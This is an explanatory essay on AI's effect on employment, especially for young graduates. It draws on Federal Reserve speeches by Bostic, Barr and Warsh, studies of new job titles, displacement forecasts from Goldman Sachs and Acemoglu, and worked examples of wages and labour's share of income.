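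People can do many AI-exposed jobs at home, which makes it hard to separate the effects of AI and remote work on hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring largely faded once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with ADP's records and still found the link. The disagreement is unresolved, but it may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements.

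A general shortage of openings is another possible cause. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to the overall fall in job openings. It finds that changes in demand for AI-related jobs also contributed, particularly for new graduates.

### Why employment and unemployment can disagree

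A gap of 19 per cent in the payroll data can occur alongside flat graduate unemployment. In the ADP sample, 57 per cent of 22- to 25-year-olds worked in exposed occupations, so an 11 per cent fall in employment there removed about 6 per cent of the age group's jobs. Growth in other occupations replaced about two-thirds of these, so the number of young people with jobs fell by 1.9 per cent in three and a half years.

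Even that small fall may not show up as unemployment. A graduate who cannot find an analyst's job may join a firm that doesn't use ADP, in which case she is employed, or go back to university, in which case Fairlie and Wu leave her out of their sample. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if every exposed job young people had lost by September 2025 had turned into unemployment, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

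The findings also depend on how researchers group people. Fairlie and Wu's graduates include programmers, but also nurses and teachers, whose prospects may be good. Averaging across all of them hides a loss in a few occupations. Comparing occupations reveals the loss, but doesn't show whether the affected workers found other jobs.

Studies of pay, which might help to explain the disagreement, also conflict. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found no effect on employment but 6.7 per cent slower growth in real wages where people used AI most. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment changed while base pay hardly did. Edlich and Slok pooled workers of all ages, which would hide a fall in employment limited to the youngest, but pooling doesn't explain the slower wage growth they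 found, particularly among low earners.

### After a missed first job

The first graduates to look for work after ChatGPT's release have been working for less than four years, so nobody can yet measure AI's effect on a whole career. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite earlier research showing that pay in the first years of a career strongly influences lifetime income. A late start matters partly because pay rises fastest when people are young. If each year of experience adds 5 per cent to pay, someone who starts a year late earns about 5 per cent less than her classmates until their pay levels off.

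AI may be making experience more valuable. A Dallas Fed analysis of February 2026 found that wages in industries exposed to AI had not fallen, even though employment of workers under 25 had. According to the Dallas Express, average weekly pay rose by 7.5 per cent nationally from the autumn of 2022, by 8.5 per cent in the most exposed industries and by 16.7 per cent in computer systems design. Davis, who wrote the analysis, argues that AI can substitute for what people learn from textbooks but not yet for what they learn on the job. Some of the rise in average pay may reflect firms employing fewer low-paid beginners.

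Young people who get hired seem to be doing reasonably well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI exposure and starting pay for young workers, and Cheremukhin and Rincker report that wage growth at ages 16 to 24 has recovered. The loss therefore falls mainly on people who aren't hired. Some of them are searching for a long time. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) finds that people out of work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic in most age and education groups. Graduates are still less likely than others to be out of work that long, but the gap is shrinking.

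Lost training is harder to measure. Junior lawyers learn by reviewing documents and junior programmers by fixing bugs, and AI is good at both. A firm that gives this work to AI saves money now and may hope to recruit experienced people later from firms that still train beginners. If many firms do this, there will be fewer experienced people to recruit. So far Hosseini and Lichtinger have found no change in how often firms that adopt AI promote their junior staff, but a shortage would take years to appear.

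Texas state records suggest that AI has already reduced recent graduates' employment and earnings, and that some students have changed what they study as a result, according to Dodini and Smith. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026) attributes part of the graduates' difficulty to lower demand for jobs whose tasks AI can do more efficiently. Experiments, however, give some reason to expect that AI could make beginners more attractive to hire, by making them useful sooner. In one customer support study described by Hosseini and Lichtinger, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 per cent on average, and novices gained most.

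## New kinds of job and the sharing of gains

People who cannot find a first job in AI-exposed work need to know what else to aim for, and Bostic complained that nobody could tell them. He called this "a frightening prospect". Alspach also quotes him saying it would be "quite useful" to work out how to talk about future jobs, so that people felt they were heading in the same direction. But new jobs can appear before anyone has described them, and economists have a fairly simple way to work out when new jobs make up for those lost.

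### When automation raises or lowers demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces demand for labour (they call this the displacement effect), though a job can lose a task without disappearing. Automation also lowers costs, which lets people buy more and raises demand for the work people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks that suit people better than machines give labour some work back (the reinstatement effect).

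Demand for labour here means the total amount that employers pay for it:

total pay = total income × labour's share of income

Suppose an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so labour receives 60 per cent of income. AI then takes over six of the 60. Suppose also, as in the table, that each new task replaces one that machines used to do, so the total stays at 100.

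| | Tasks people do | Total income | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 1,000 | 600 |
| AI takes six tasks and costs 30% less than people | 54 | 1,018 | 550 |
| AI takes six tasks and income rises by 12% | 54 | 1,120 | 605 |
| AI costs 30% less, and five new tasks appear | 59 | 1,030 | 608 |

In the second row, AI saves 30 per cent on tasks that make up 6 per cent of costs. The economy is 1.8 per cent richer, but total pay falls by about 8 per cent. For pay to recover without new tasks, income would have to rise by 11 per cent. Even if the software were free, it would save only 6 per cent directly, so income could rise that much only if people then used far more of the cheaper tasks, as they once did with cotton cloth.

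AI that is only slightly cheaper than people is therefore the worst case for workers, because it takes over just as many tasks but makes the country hardly any richer. Better AI would increase the productivity effect, though it would probably also take over more tasks. An 8 per cent fall in total pay could mean 8 per cent fewer jobs, the same number of jobs at lower pay, or some of each, and Bostic's forecast is only about the number of jobs.

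Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that all three effects became worse for American workers in the three decades before their paper: displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, reinstatement weakened, and productivity grew more slowly. They inferred this from industry data, including changes in labour's share of income, without observing the tasks themselves. Labour's share also falls when companies in an industry gain the power to charge more, so some of the fall that looks like the result of automation may come from weaker competition.

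### New job titles since 1940

In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues measured new work more directly. Americans describe their jobs to the Census Bureau in their own words, and clerks sort the answers using an index of about 35,000 occupational titles. When clerks keep seeing a title that is missing from the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared the editions published from 1930 to 2018 to find new titles, then removed those that only reworded old ones. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new work because "software developer" was already in the index.

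The index gained airplane designers in 1950, mental-health counsellors in 1970, conference planners in 1990 and wind turbine technicians in 2010. It also gained sommeliers in 2010 and drama therapists in 2018, jobs that arose more from rising incomes and changing tastes than from any invention.

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 had a job title that the Census Bureau's index did not contain in 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production work. The Bureau doesn't report how many people hold each title, so they assumed that if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, 40 per cent of its workers held them. They could check this in the 1940 census, where occupations with more new titles did have more people holding them, but the increase was less than one for one. The 60 per cent estimate may therefore be too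 high.

It also doesn't show that new jobs made up for lost ones, because the Bureau rarely removes titles that nobody uses any more. And many new titles are specialisms within old trades, such as solar photovoltaic electrician, which was new in 2018.

If the change had been steady, the share of people working under pre-1940 titles would have fallen by about 1.2 per cent a year. At that pace, about 9 million of today's 160 million American workers would hold titles that had appeared in the past five years. By this rough estimate, there would in principle be plenty of new work if AI displaced 1.6 million people over five years, but too little if it displaced 16 million, even if displaced people got every new job.

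From 1940 to 1980, new job titles were spread across occupations much as existing jobs were, including middle-paid factory and office work. After 1980, far fewer appeared in middle-paid occupations. People who had not been to college mostly got new jobs in low-paid personal and health services instead. For graduates, new professional jobs fully offset the decline. Graduates have therefore relied on professional occupations for new work for 40 years, and language models are good at many professional tasks.

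### Inventions that create work

Autor and colleagues also tested which inventions lead to new job titles. They compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation, one of what it produces and one of the tasks its workers do. They expected inventions whose patents matched an occupation's products to make its workers more useful, and inventions whose patents matched its tasks to replace them. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the products of nail technicians, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matched the tasks of laundry workers.

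New job titles appeared and employment grew in occupations where inventions improved what the occupation produced. Inventions that took over tasks created no new titles and reduced employment. A growing occupation might attract inventors, which would make the inventions look more helpful than they were, so Autor and colleagues repeated the analysis using only inventions that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results held. They also found signs that automation had reduced employment more since 1980 than before, while the benefits of the other inventions had not increased, but they caution that their measures are too rough to settle this.

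The two kinds of invention often affect the same occupations. That offers some hope to the attorneys Bostic spoke about at Emory, because AI could make new legal services possible even as it takes over some of their tasks. The effect depends on how a firm uses it. A law firm that uses a language model to review its usual contracts with fewer people is automating work. If the firm also uses the model to review contracts for small businesses that could never afford a lawyer, it may need people with a new speciality.

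### Jobs that nobody foresaw

In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant. In 1910 both wrote "Inventor, aeroplane", and the census index of occupations had no entry for airplane designers until 1950. An economist in 1900 could not have predicted what bicycle merchants would do next. People have rarely foreseen new jobs, so their failure to imagine any now is weak evidence that none will come.

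The prospect of new kinds of job is a good reply to a prediction of permanent mass unemployment, but Bostic did not predict that. He said that people who expected to lose their work had nothing to fall back on. Jobs that appear in her grandchildren's time would not comfort a bookkeeper in that position, because she needs new work that arrives soon enough and that she can do.

At a Federal Reserve forum in November 2026, economists warned that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The phrase refers to the surge of Chinese imports that hurt many American factory towns in the 2000s. The country gained cheaper goods, but many who lost factory jobs lived in the wrong place or had the wrong skills for the kinds of work that were growing.

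Autor and colleagues used the same episode to study new work and found that new job titles appeared more slowly in occupations that faced Chinese competition, even after they accounted for changes in employment. This matters for Bostic's complaint because it suggests that new work is least likely to appear in the occupations where workers most need it. If AI reduces demand for bookkeeping, employers will probably invent fewer new kinds of bookkeeping job, and a displaced bookkeeper will have to move to a different occupation.

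### AI-related jobs so far

In June 2026, Hale reported in *Some businesses expect to hire more workers thanks to AI* that two in three managers responsible for IT purchases expected AI to increase hiring. This is a forecast by managers who may well be optimistic about the technology they choose, and the extra hiring could be for existing jobs rather than new kinds of job.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2025 that one in ten job advertisements in the financial sector referred to AI, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fed's Barr discusses AI adoption by banks and its risks* (2025). Most of these advertisements could be for familiar jobs, such as a bank analyst position that requires the ability to use AI.

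Hosseini and Lichtinger identified firms as AI adopters if they had advertised for people to install it, and these advertisements come closer to showing new work. But a firm needed only one advertisement to count as an adopter, so the 10,600 or so adopters could have created anywhere from about 10,000 such jobs to enough for a large new profession. Few of the jobs probably went to beginners, since junior employment fell at these firms.

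Barr said a year later that AI was "even creating new occupations", but neither his remark nor any of these figures shows how many people work in them. The Census Bureau's index may not help for some time. Half the new titles entered it no earlier than about ten years before their use in books peaked, so the jobs AI is creating in 2026 may still be listed under older names, as the Wrights' job was.

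### Bostic's advice about data centres

Bostic had partly answered this question a month before he asked it in Atlanta. In the September interview, Donastorg asked what he would say to people who had spent a year looking for work and sent hundreds of applications. He told them to find out where "the emergent jobs" were likely to be and get skills in those areas. He said data centres "are, at their heart, construction projects", so he expected construction trades to be among the more widely available jobs. He also pointed to the money going into power generation, pipelines, broadband and advanced manufacturing in the South, and said small firms and contractors should look for ways to take part.

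This advice is practical because language models cannot wire a building and construction was still adding jobs in November 2026. But these are mostly existing occupations with a new customer, so they are not the new job categories he asked for in October. They may also be out of reach for some displaced workers. A 23-year-old who wanted to be an analyst could start an apprenticeship as an electrician, but a 55-year-old payroll clerk probably could not.

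Construction work also lasts only as long as the building continues. Suppose a region starts five data centres a year, each of which needs 1,000 builders for two years and 50 permanent staff afterwards. By the second year, the region has 10,000 construction jobs. If it stops starting new centres after ten years, all 10,000 jobs are gone two years later, and the 50 finished centres employ 2,500 people. The numbers are invented, but a fall in employment is realistic because data centres need few people to run them.

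Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that the data-centre boom reduces total demand for labour even while the centres are being built. Data centres use enormous amounts of capital and very few workers, and he thinks they are drawing investment away from housing and manufacturing. The same money would employ far more people if companies spent it on factories, offices or warehouses. As a result, he expects slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages, but not mass unemployment.

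His argument depends on the money having been diverted from other projects. If some of it would otherwise have stayed in technology companies' bank accounts or gone abroad, then part of the construction work is extra. Manufacturers of equipment for data centres have also been hiring. Still, interest rates were rising in the autumn of 2026, which makes it harder to borrow for a housing development, so at least some of the electricians working on data centres would probably have had work anyway. The loss when the boom ends would also be smaller, because electricians can go back to wiring houses.

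### What happened to workers who joined the last boom

*What Happened to Workers Who Joined the Last Tech Boom?* (Matray 2026) gives a reason for caution about the usual advice to worried graduates, which is to move into the technology that is growing. Matray, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, and Johan Hombert of the business school HEC Paris followed skilled workers who started their careers in French information and communication technology during the dot-com boom. They used France because its records track the same person across employers for many years, and the United States has no comparable public source.

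At the height of the technology boom, in 1999 and 2001, about a quarter of skilled workers entering the French labour market started in technology, up from about 11 per cent in 1994. They earned 8 per cent more at first than similar people who started elsewhere, but 15 years later they earned 7.7 per cent less. If the gap changed at a steady rate, they earned more for the first seven or eight years, and their total earnings were about the same as the other group's after 15 years and would fall behind after that.

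Matray argues that the evidence points to skills losing their value as the cause, rather than the stock market crash of the early 2000s. These people had learned a technology while companies were still working out how to use it, and their knowledge went out of date. American technology companies drew in young people in a similar way. Their share of skilled workers under 30 rose from about 12 per cent in 1995 to nearly 17 per cent in 2000.

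The same thing could happen faster with AI, since skill at getting good results from this year's models may be of little use with next year's. A graduate who takes a job installing AI agents could do well for a few years until that work is automated. In this respect, Bostic's advice about construction trades looks better than advice to pursue AI jobs, because an electrician's skills go out of date slowly. But the French study covers one country and one boom, and it compares technology workers with people who had good jobs elsewhere, so someone whose alternative is unemployment might still be right to take the AI job.

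### Retraining

In his November 2025 speech, Barr cited a New York Fed survey in which firms said they planned to retrain workers for AI. The survey does not show whether retrained workers kept their jobs or earned more.

Retraining by employers also does not reach people who were never hired, which is where Bostic sees the problem. If AI reduces employment mainly through unfilled posts, the people who lose most, such as graduates a firm decided not to hire, have no employer to pay for their training and depend on public programmes, colleges or their own savings. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted programmes over sweeping ones because AI will affect some workers much more than others. People who were never hired are hard to target, though, because no layoff notice identifies them.

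Deciding whether to retrain can be hard even for somebody who knows which job to train for. Suppose a bookkeeper could find other work at $45,000 a year but instead spends a year and $5,000 training for a job that pays $50,000. The training costs her $50,000 in fees and lost pay, and she needs ten years in the new job to earn it back. This may be worth it at 30 but probably isn't at 58. If the extra pay fades as it did in France, she may never recover the cost. A better description of future jobs would help her choose, but it would not reduce the time she needs to earn back what she spent.

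### Where a saving goes

Bostic also asked who would share in the benefits. When AI lowers a firm's costs, the savings can go to its workers as higher pay, to its customers as lower prices, or to the owners of the firm and its AI supplier as profit.

Ocean Solutions saves about 63 hours a month on billing. If an hour of staff time costs $40, that is about $30,000 a year before the cost of the software. If the company has ten operations staff and sales of $1 million, it could give each of them a $3,000 raise, cut its prices by 3 per cent, or keep the money. Mahmood told Alspach that the company had put stable prices first, but it was worth asking whether workers could have more of the benefit.

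American consumer prices rose by 3.7 per cent in the year to November 2026, so a company that charges the same as it did a year ago has become cheaper in real terms. Part of the saving may therefore be going to clients who don't notice it.

Over time, strong competition can also pass the savings from AI on to customers, most of whom are workers. The first firm to use AI can keep its prices the same and take the saving as profit. Once its competitors use AI too, one of them will cut prices to win customers, and the others will have to follow. If prices across the economy fell by 3 per cent and wages did not change, people with jobs could buy about 3 per cent more, including those whose own employers shared none of the savings with them. People without a wage would benefit much less.

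### Weak hiring and bargaining power

A firm has no need to share its savings with staff unless they might otherwise leave, so pay depends partly on how easily they could find another job. Suppose an analyst adds $6,000 a month to her firm's income. If she left, she could expect about $4,000 a month on average, allowing for the time it would take to find work. Both sides are better off with any wage between these two amounts. If they split the difference, she earns $5,000:

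wage = what she could expect elsewhere + half of (what the firm would lose − what she could expect elsewhere)

Suppose AI makes her more productive, and she now adds $6,400. At the same time, firms are leaving posts unfilled, so what she could expect elsewhere falls to $3,600. Half the difference is now $1,400, so she still earns $5,000. The firm gets the whole $400 gain without cutting her pay or threatening her job.

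She could also do worse if software could take over much of her work, because the firm would then lose less than $6,400 when she left. If it would lose only $5,000, her wage under the formula would be $4,300, even though she would be producing more than before. Employers seldom cut pay openly, so she would probably get several years of small raises instead.

Unfilled posts can therefore affect people who keep their jobs as well as those looking for one. This is consistent with the few job changes and weak wage growth of 2026, though high costs and interest rates could explain those too. Some workers are in a stronger position than the analyst, because firms still have to compete for experienced people in fields such as computer systems design, where pay has risen quickly.

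### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income shows how workers across the economy have done relative to owners. Between April and June 2026 it was 52.8 per cent, the lowest on record, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), a report of a speech by Barr. The share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until 2001, when it began to fall. It fell faster after the pandemic, and especially fast in the past year.

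A different measure shows a similar decline. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) cites calculations by the Wall Street Journal columnist Greg Ip that wages and benefits fell from 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 per cent. If workers still had their 1980 share, employed Americans would receive about $12,000 more a year on average.

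Language models cannot have caused most of the fall in labour's share of income, because it began two decades before ChatGPT. Barr gave three explanations from earlier research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries that a few companies dominate, and workers' weaker bargaining power. He also said that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital account for some of the fall, but not all.

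AI may have contributed to the steep drop in labour's share over the past year, and it could have done so without replacing anyone. If the companies that sell AI and its equipment make very large profits, total profits grow faster than total pay and labour's share falls. Pay does not have to fall with it. In the third row of the earlier table, workers' share drops from 60 to 54 per cent while their total pay rises slightly.

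### What executives and employees expect

Bostic said many workers did not think they would capture any of the gains. In the international survey of executives, however, employees were more optimistic about employment than their managers. In an American firm of 1,000 people, the average manager's forecast would mean 12 fewer jobs after three years, while the average employee's would mean five more.

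These findings can both be right. An employee may expect her firm to grow because of AI and still expect the owners to keep the gains. She may also be hopeful about her own firm but gloomy about the economy. The survey also left out job seekers, who have the most reason for pessimism.

The executives' other answers show why they expect to need fewer people. Yotzov and colleagues report that executives across the four countries expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years but output by only 0.8 per cent. In Bessen's formula, sales would grow by a little under 0.6 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in productivity. The executives are in effect predicting that their customers will not want enough extra work to keep everyone busy. If prices do not change, pay per worker would have to rise by about 1.5 per cent more than it would without AI just for staff to keep their share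 of sales.

Employees who expect more jobs have little reason to retrain or ask for promises about staffing. If their managers, who expect fewer, are right, those employees will find out only when a colleague leaves and nobody replaces her. If the employees are right, some firms are turning away people they will need.

Bostic partly treated workers' pessimism as a communication problem that a clearer picture of future jobs could ease. That would help if workers were wrong about their prospects. But their share of income has fallen over 25 years, which gives them reason to doubt that they will share in the gains, so higher pay would probably persuade more of them than better communication.

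### Barr on AI and inequality

Barr spoke about these questions at Yale University on 12 November 2026, a month after Bostic's talk, in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (Barr, 2026). He returned to scenarios he had explored earlier in the year. In his July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, he had raised the possibility that lower- and middle-income workers would benefit most from AI. At Yale he put more weight on what could prevent this.

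He thinks much depends on competition between AI companies. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes him describing a future in which AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity, with gains widely shared", much as the internet did. Small businesses could then get skills and information that only large ones can afford now. If a few companies dominate instead, most of the gains would go to their owners and managers, small firms would struggle to get comparable technology, and labour's share of income would keep falling.

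Cheap AI would help savings reach customers, because every firm in an industry could use it and none could keep its prices high for long. But it would not protect jobs, because the cheaper AI is, the more often employers will find it worth using instead of hiring. A bookkeeper could therefore lose her job in either of Barr's futures, but in the good one she would pay lower prices and perhaps have more small firms to apply to. This is consistent with the task framework, in which labour has the best chance of gaining from higher spending when the saving is large.

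Barr saw some grounds for optimism. Competition had kept access to AI fairly broad so far, according to IANS's *US* (2026), and many businesses might manage with small language models instead of the most advanced ones. He said there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" and significant evidence that it was making some workers more productive. But he saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. He thought firms would automate predictable, clearly bounded tasks first, and that people whose work involved judgement, relationships or coordination were more likely to benefit.

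Like Bostic, Barr did not say how many jobs AI would remove. He asked the country to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions" but did not predict them. Bostic had appealed to the technology industry to imagine new jobs. Barr said the outcome would also depend on workers' bargaining power, investment in training, and help for people changing occupations. These are largely matters for employers and governments, and technology companies cannot settle them by imagining new jobs.

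If the gains do go mainly to owners, most workers will not get them back as shareholders. The Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of household finances found that the richest tenth of households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half about 2 per cent. The 40 per cent of households in between, which include many office workers, held only 17 per cent of publicly traded stocks by value. In a separate survey, 31 per cent of people lacked the cash for a $500 emergency expense, so they would find it very hard to take a year off to retrain.

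## How large the displacement could be, and how soon

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years. In the United States, that would be about 1.1 million jobs. The American executives expected a cut of 1.2 per cent, or about 1.9 million jobs. Neither cut seems "fairly significant" compared with ordinary turnover, since about 3 per cent of American employees leave their employers every month and, at the October 2026 rate, 1.9 million leave in 11 days.

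Turnover is the wrong measure of how large the executives' forecast loss is, though, because it counts people leaving jobs without subtracting the similar number hired in the same month. The executives forecast a net loss, the gap between the number of jobs in three years' time and the number there would have been without AI. At October's rate, Americans would leave their employers about 187 million times in those three years. With turnover that high, employers could easily cut 1.9 million jobs without layoffs, by leaving one in a hundred of the vacated posts empty and creating no others to make up for it.

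The loss is better compared with normal job growth. Joseph Briggs, who leads the global economics team at Goldman Sachs Research, said in a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026 that the United States creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. That is a net gain of about 1 million a year, so the loss the executives forecast equals nearly two-thirds of three years' growth. In late 2026, payrolls were hardly growing, and a loss of that size, 53,000 jobs a month, would have been enough to make them shrink.

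The executives were also describing only their own firms. Yotzov and colleagues did not ask them to account for the jobs created when people spend the higher incomes AI brings. Those jobs could make the loss across the whole economy smaller.

### Forecasts by finance chiefs and economists

In the survey of finance chiefs by Duke University and two Reserve Banks, 44 per cent of about 750 respondents planned some job cuts related to AI, Fortune (2026) reported in March. The researchers calculated that these cuts would remove about 502,000 of 125 million jobs in 2026, or 0.4 per cent, and that roughly half of the jobs lost would be white-collar. Fortune called this a ninefold increase on the 55,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI the year before. But much of the increase may come from the change of measure, because the survey figure is based on plans that executives reported privately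 and the earlier one on what companies said publicly.

Three years at 0.4 per cent would come to 1.2 per cent, the figure the American executives expected in the other survey. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Atlanta Fed helps to run both surveys and they took place at about the same time. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), which draws on the finance survey, reports little evidence of near-term job losses from AI, although larger companies expected to shift from routine clerical work towards skilled technical work.

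Briggs's forecast is several times larger. He expects AI to displace about 9 per cent of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. He starts from a forecast that AI will raise output per worker by 15 per cent once firms have fully adopted it, and multiplies this by a ratio from past technologies. According to the Miami Herald, each 1 per cent of productivity growth from technology tended to raise the job destruction rate by about half a percentage point over the next two years.

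The forecast is sensitive to that ratio. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong had used the same 15 per cent productivity gain but estimated that only 6 to 7 per cent of jobs would be displaced. A ratio of 0.5 would give 7.5 per cent, and a ratio of 0.6 would give 9 per cent. The bank's January and June forecasts differ by about 4 million jobs, although its estimate of the productivity gain had not changed.

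Briggs also uses "displacement" differently, to mean that 15 million people have to leave their positions and find new ones. He expects the economy to create more than enough jobs for them. He says absorbing them would require job creation to run about 5 per cent faster than usual. Five per cent of 30 million is 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over ten years, which would be only just enough. If job creation did not speed up, nearly all of the 15 million could become a net loss.

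Daron Acemoglu of MIT, co-author of the task framework, also appeared on the podcast and is less confident that new jobs will keep pace. He expects a net loss within five years of "less than two to four percent". He thinks the eight or nine million people in customer service and back-office work are the most vulnerable. Two per cent of all jobs is equivalent to more than a third of the jobs in that group, and 4 per cent to about three-quarters, so even the losses in his cautious range could mean a severe decline in particular occupations.

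The table puts these forecasts into the same unit, using 160 million workers except where the forecaster gave a number of jobs.

| Forecast | Period | US jobs | Share of jobs | Average per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American executives, in Yotzov and colleagues | 3 years from late 2025 | 1.9 million | 1.2% | 0.4% | Net change at existing firms |
| Finance chiefs, in Fortune | 2026 | 0.5 million | 0.4% | 0.4% | Planned cuts related to AI |
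| Acemoglu, in Goldman Sachs | 5 years from mid-2026 | Under 3.2–6.4 million | Under 2–4% | Under 0.4–0.8% | Net loss |
| Briggs, in Goldman Sachs | 10 years | 15 million | 9% | 0.9% | People who must change jobs |

The totals range from half a million to 15 million, but much of that difference comes from the length of the forecasts. The yearly rates differ by little more than a factor of two, at around half a per cent to one per cent of jobs. The largest figure also includes people who may find other work.

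### When the losses would come

Briggs expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year if the displacement is spread out. If 1.5 million people a year lose their jobs to AI and each takes four months to find another, about 500,000 of them are unemployed at any time, which adds 0.3 points to the unemployment rate. If the same 15 million people lost their jobs within two years instead of ten, it would add about 1.5 points, and probably more, because with so many people looking at once, each would take longer to find work.

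His later research suggests that the losses would come in bursts. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published ten days after Bostic's talk, reported that companies have historically waited for downturns to make the layoffs that automation allows. Routine jobs likewise disappeared mostly around recessions. In November, Goldman expected low hiring and low firing to last one more year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The timing of the losses may therefore depend as much on when the next recession comes as on when the next AI model is released.

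AI's effect on jobs so far is a small fraction of what Briggs forecasts. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (April 2026) estimates that AI had reduced payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, after subtracting the jobs it helped to create. Briggs's forecast of 15 million displaced workers averages 125,000 a month. His figure doesn't subtract new jobs, but even allowing for that, displacement would have to speed up a great deal to reach it.

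Company announcements do not show displacement speeding up. Between May 2023 and October 2026, companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI, about 5,000 a month. Over the same period, building data centres added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend, according to the Goldman figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告：裁员20万背后 数据中心建设增32万岗位* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the same research, adds that companies had recently become noticeably less likely to name AI as the reason for a layoff. This evidence does not cover posts that employers left unfilled.

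### Scenarios from the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve officials have been reluctant to forecast job losses and have described scenarios instead. In his February 2026 speech, Barr set out three scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how fast firms adopt it.

In the gradual scenario, AI spreads as electricity or the personal computer did, perhaps a bit faster. Some occupations disappear and others emerge. Productivity grows at least as strongly as in the late 1990s, real wages rise, and unemployment may go up for a while because displaced workers lack the skills for the new jobs. This scenario requires that adoption be slow enough for students and workers to change what they learn, and that many affected workers retrain successfully.

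Barr calls the rapid scenario a "jobless boom". AI agents take over a range of professional and service occupations, while robots and self-driving vehicles do much of the work in factories and transport. Start-ups built around AI drive out firms that cannot adapt, layoffs soar, and a large part of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". This scenario requires progress in robotics as well as in language models, and it requires new firms to grow quickly and take business from old ones. Surveys of existing firms would be slow to detect that shift.

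In Barr's third scenario, progress stalls because developers run short of training data, electricity or money. He cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. AI might still become as common as email, but it would add only modestly to productivity, and the main danger would be to the financial system rather than to jobs. In February, Barr judged that the research fitted the gradual scenario best, but he didn't rule out something more extreme later. AI capabilities have kept improving since then, so a stall now looks more likely to start with investors than with the technology.

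Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's new chair, described three AI scenarios in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes at length. He called AI "super intelligence", the name President Trump has told federal agencies to use. In the best scenario, workers and owners share the gains from higher productivity, growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment. This requires AI to make most workers more useful.

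Growth is also above average in Warsh's second scenario, but AI displaces some jobs rather than complementing them, and displaced workers have trouble moving to new ones. Unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. In the third scenario, AI disappoints investors after years of heavy spending. Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more noticeably. The economy eventually recovers, but without the productivity gains.

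Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". He added that many other outcomes were possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). Given those caveats, there is no basis for assigning each scenario a one-in-three chance, or for reading the second as a Federal Reserve prediction of job losses. Warsh did spend more time on the downsides of AI than in his earlier speeches, according to Rugaber (2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

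Warsh's second scenario is closest to Bostic's view. Bostic expects a lot of replacement and worries that displaced workers have nothing to move to, the kind of friction that raises unemployment in Warsh's scenario. In Barr's gradual scenario, the present looks much as Bostic describes it, but new occupations appear in time. The jobless boom is less like Bostic's view because it depends on soaring layoffs, whereas Bostic describes attrition.

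If AI disappoints, it would become clear how many employers had left jobs unfilled only because they expected AI to improve, as Bostic described in February. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, described the same hesitation that month. She said businesses were still finding out what AI would and would not do for them and would think about hiring once they knew, according to Axios' *Fed governor Barr*.

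### How many firms and workers use AI

The Census Bureau asks businesses every few weeks whether they use AI. In December 2025, 17 per cent did, according to Barr, and the figure Goldman published a year later was 25 per cent. CFi.CN reports that 28.2 per cent plan to use it within six months, which probably includes those that already do. If adoption keeps growing by about eight percentage points a year, half of American businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2029.

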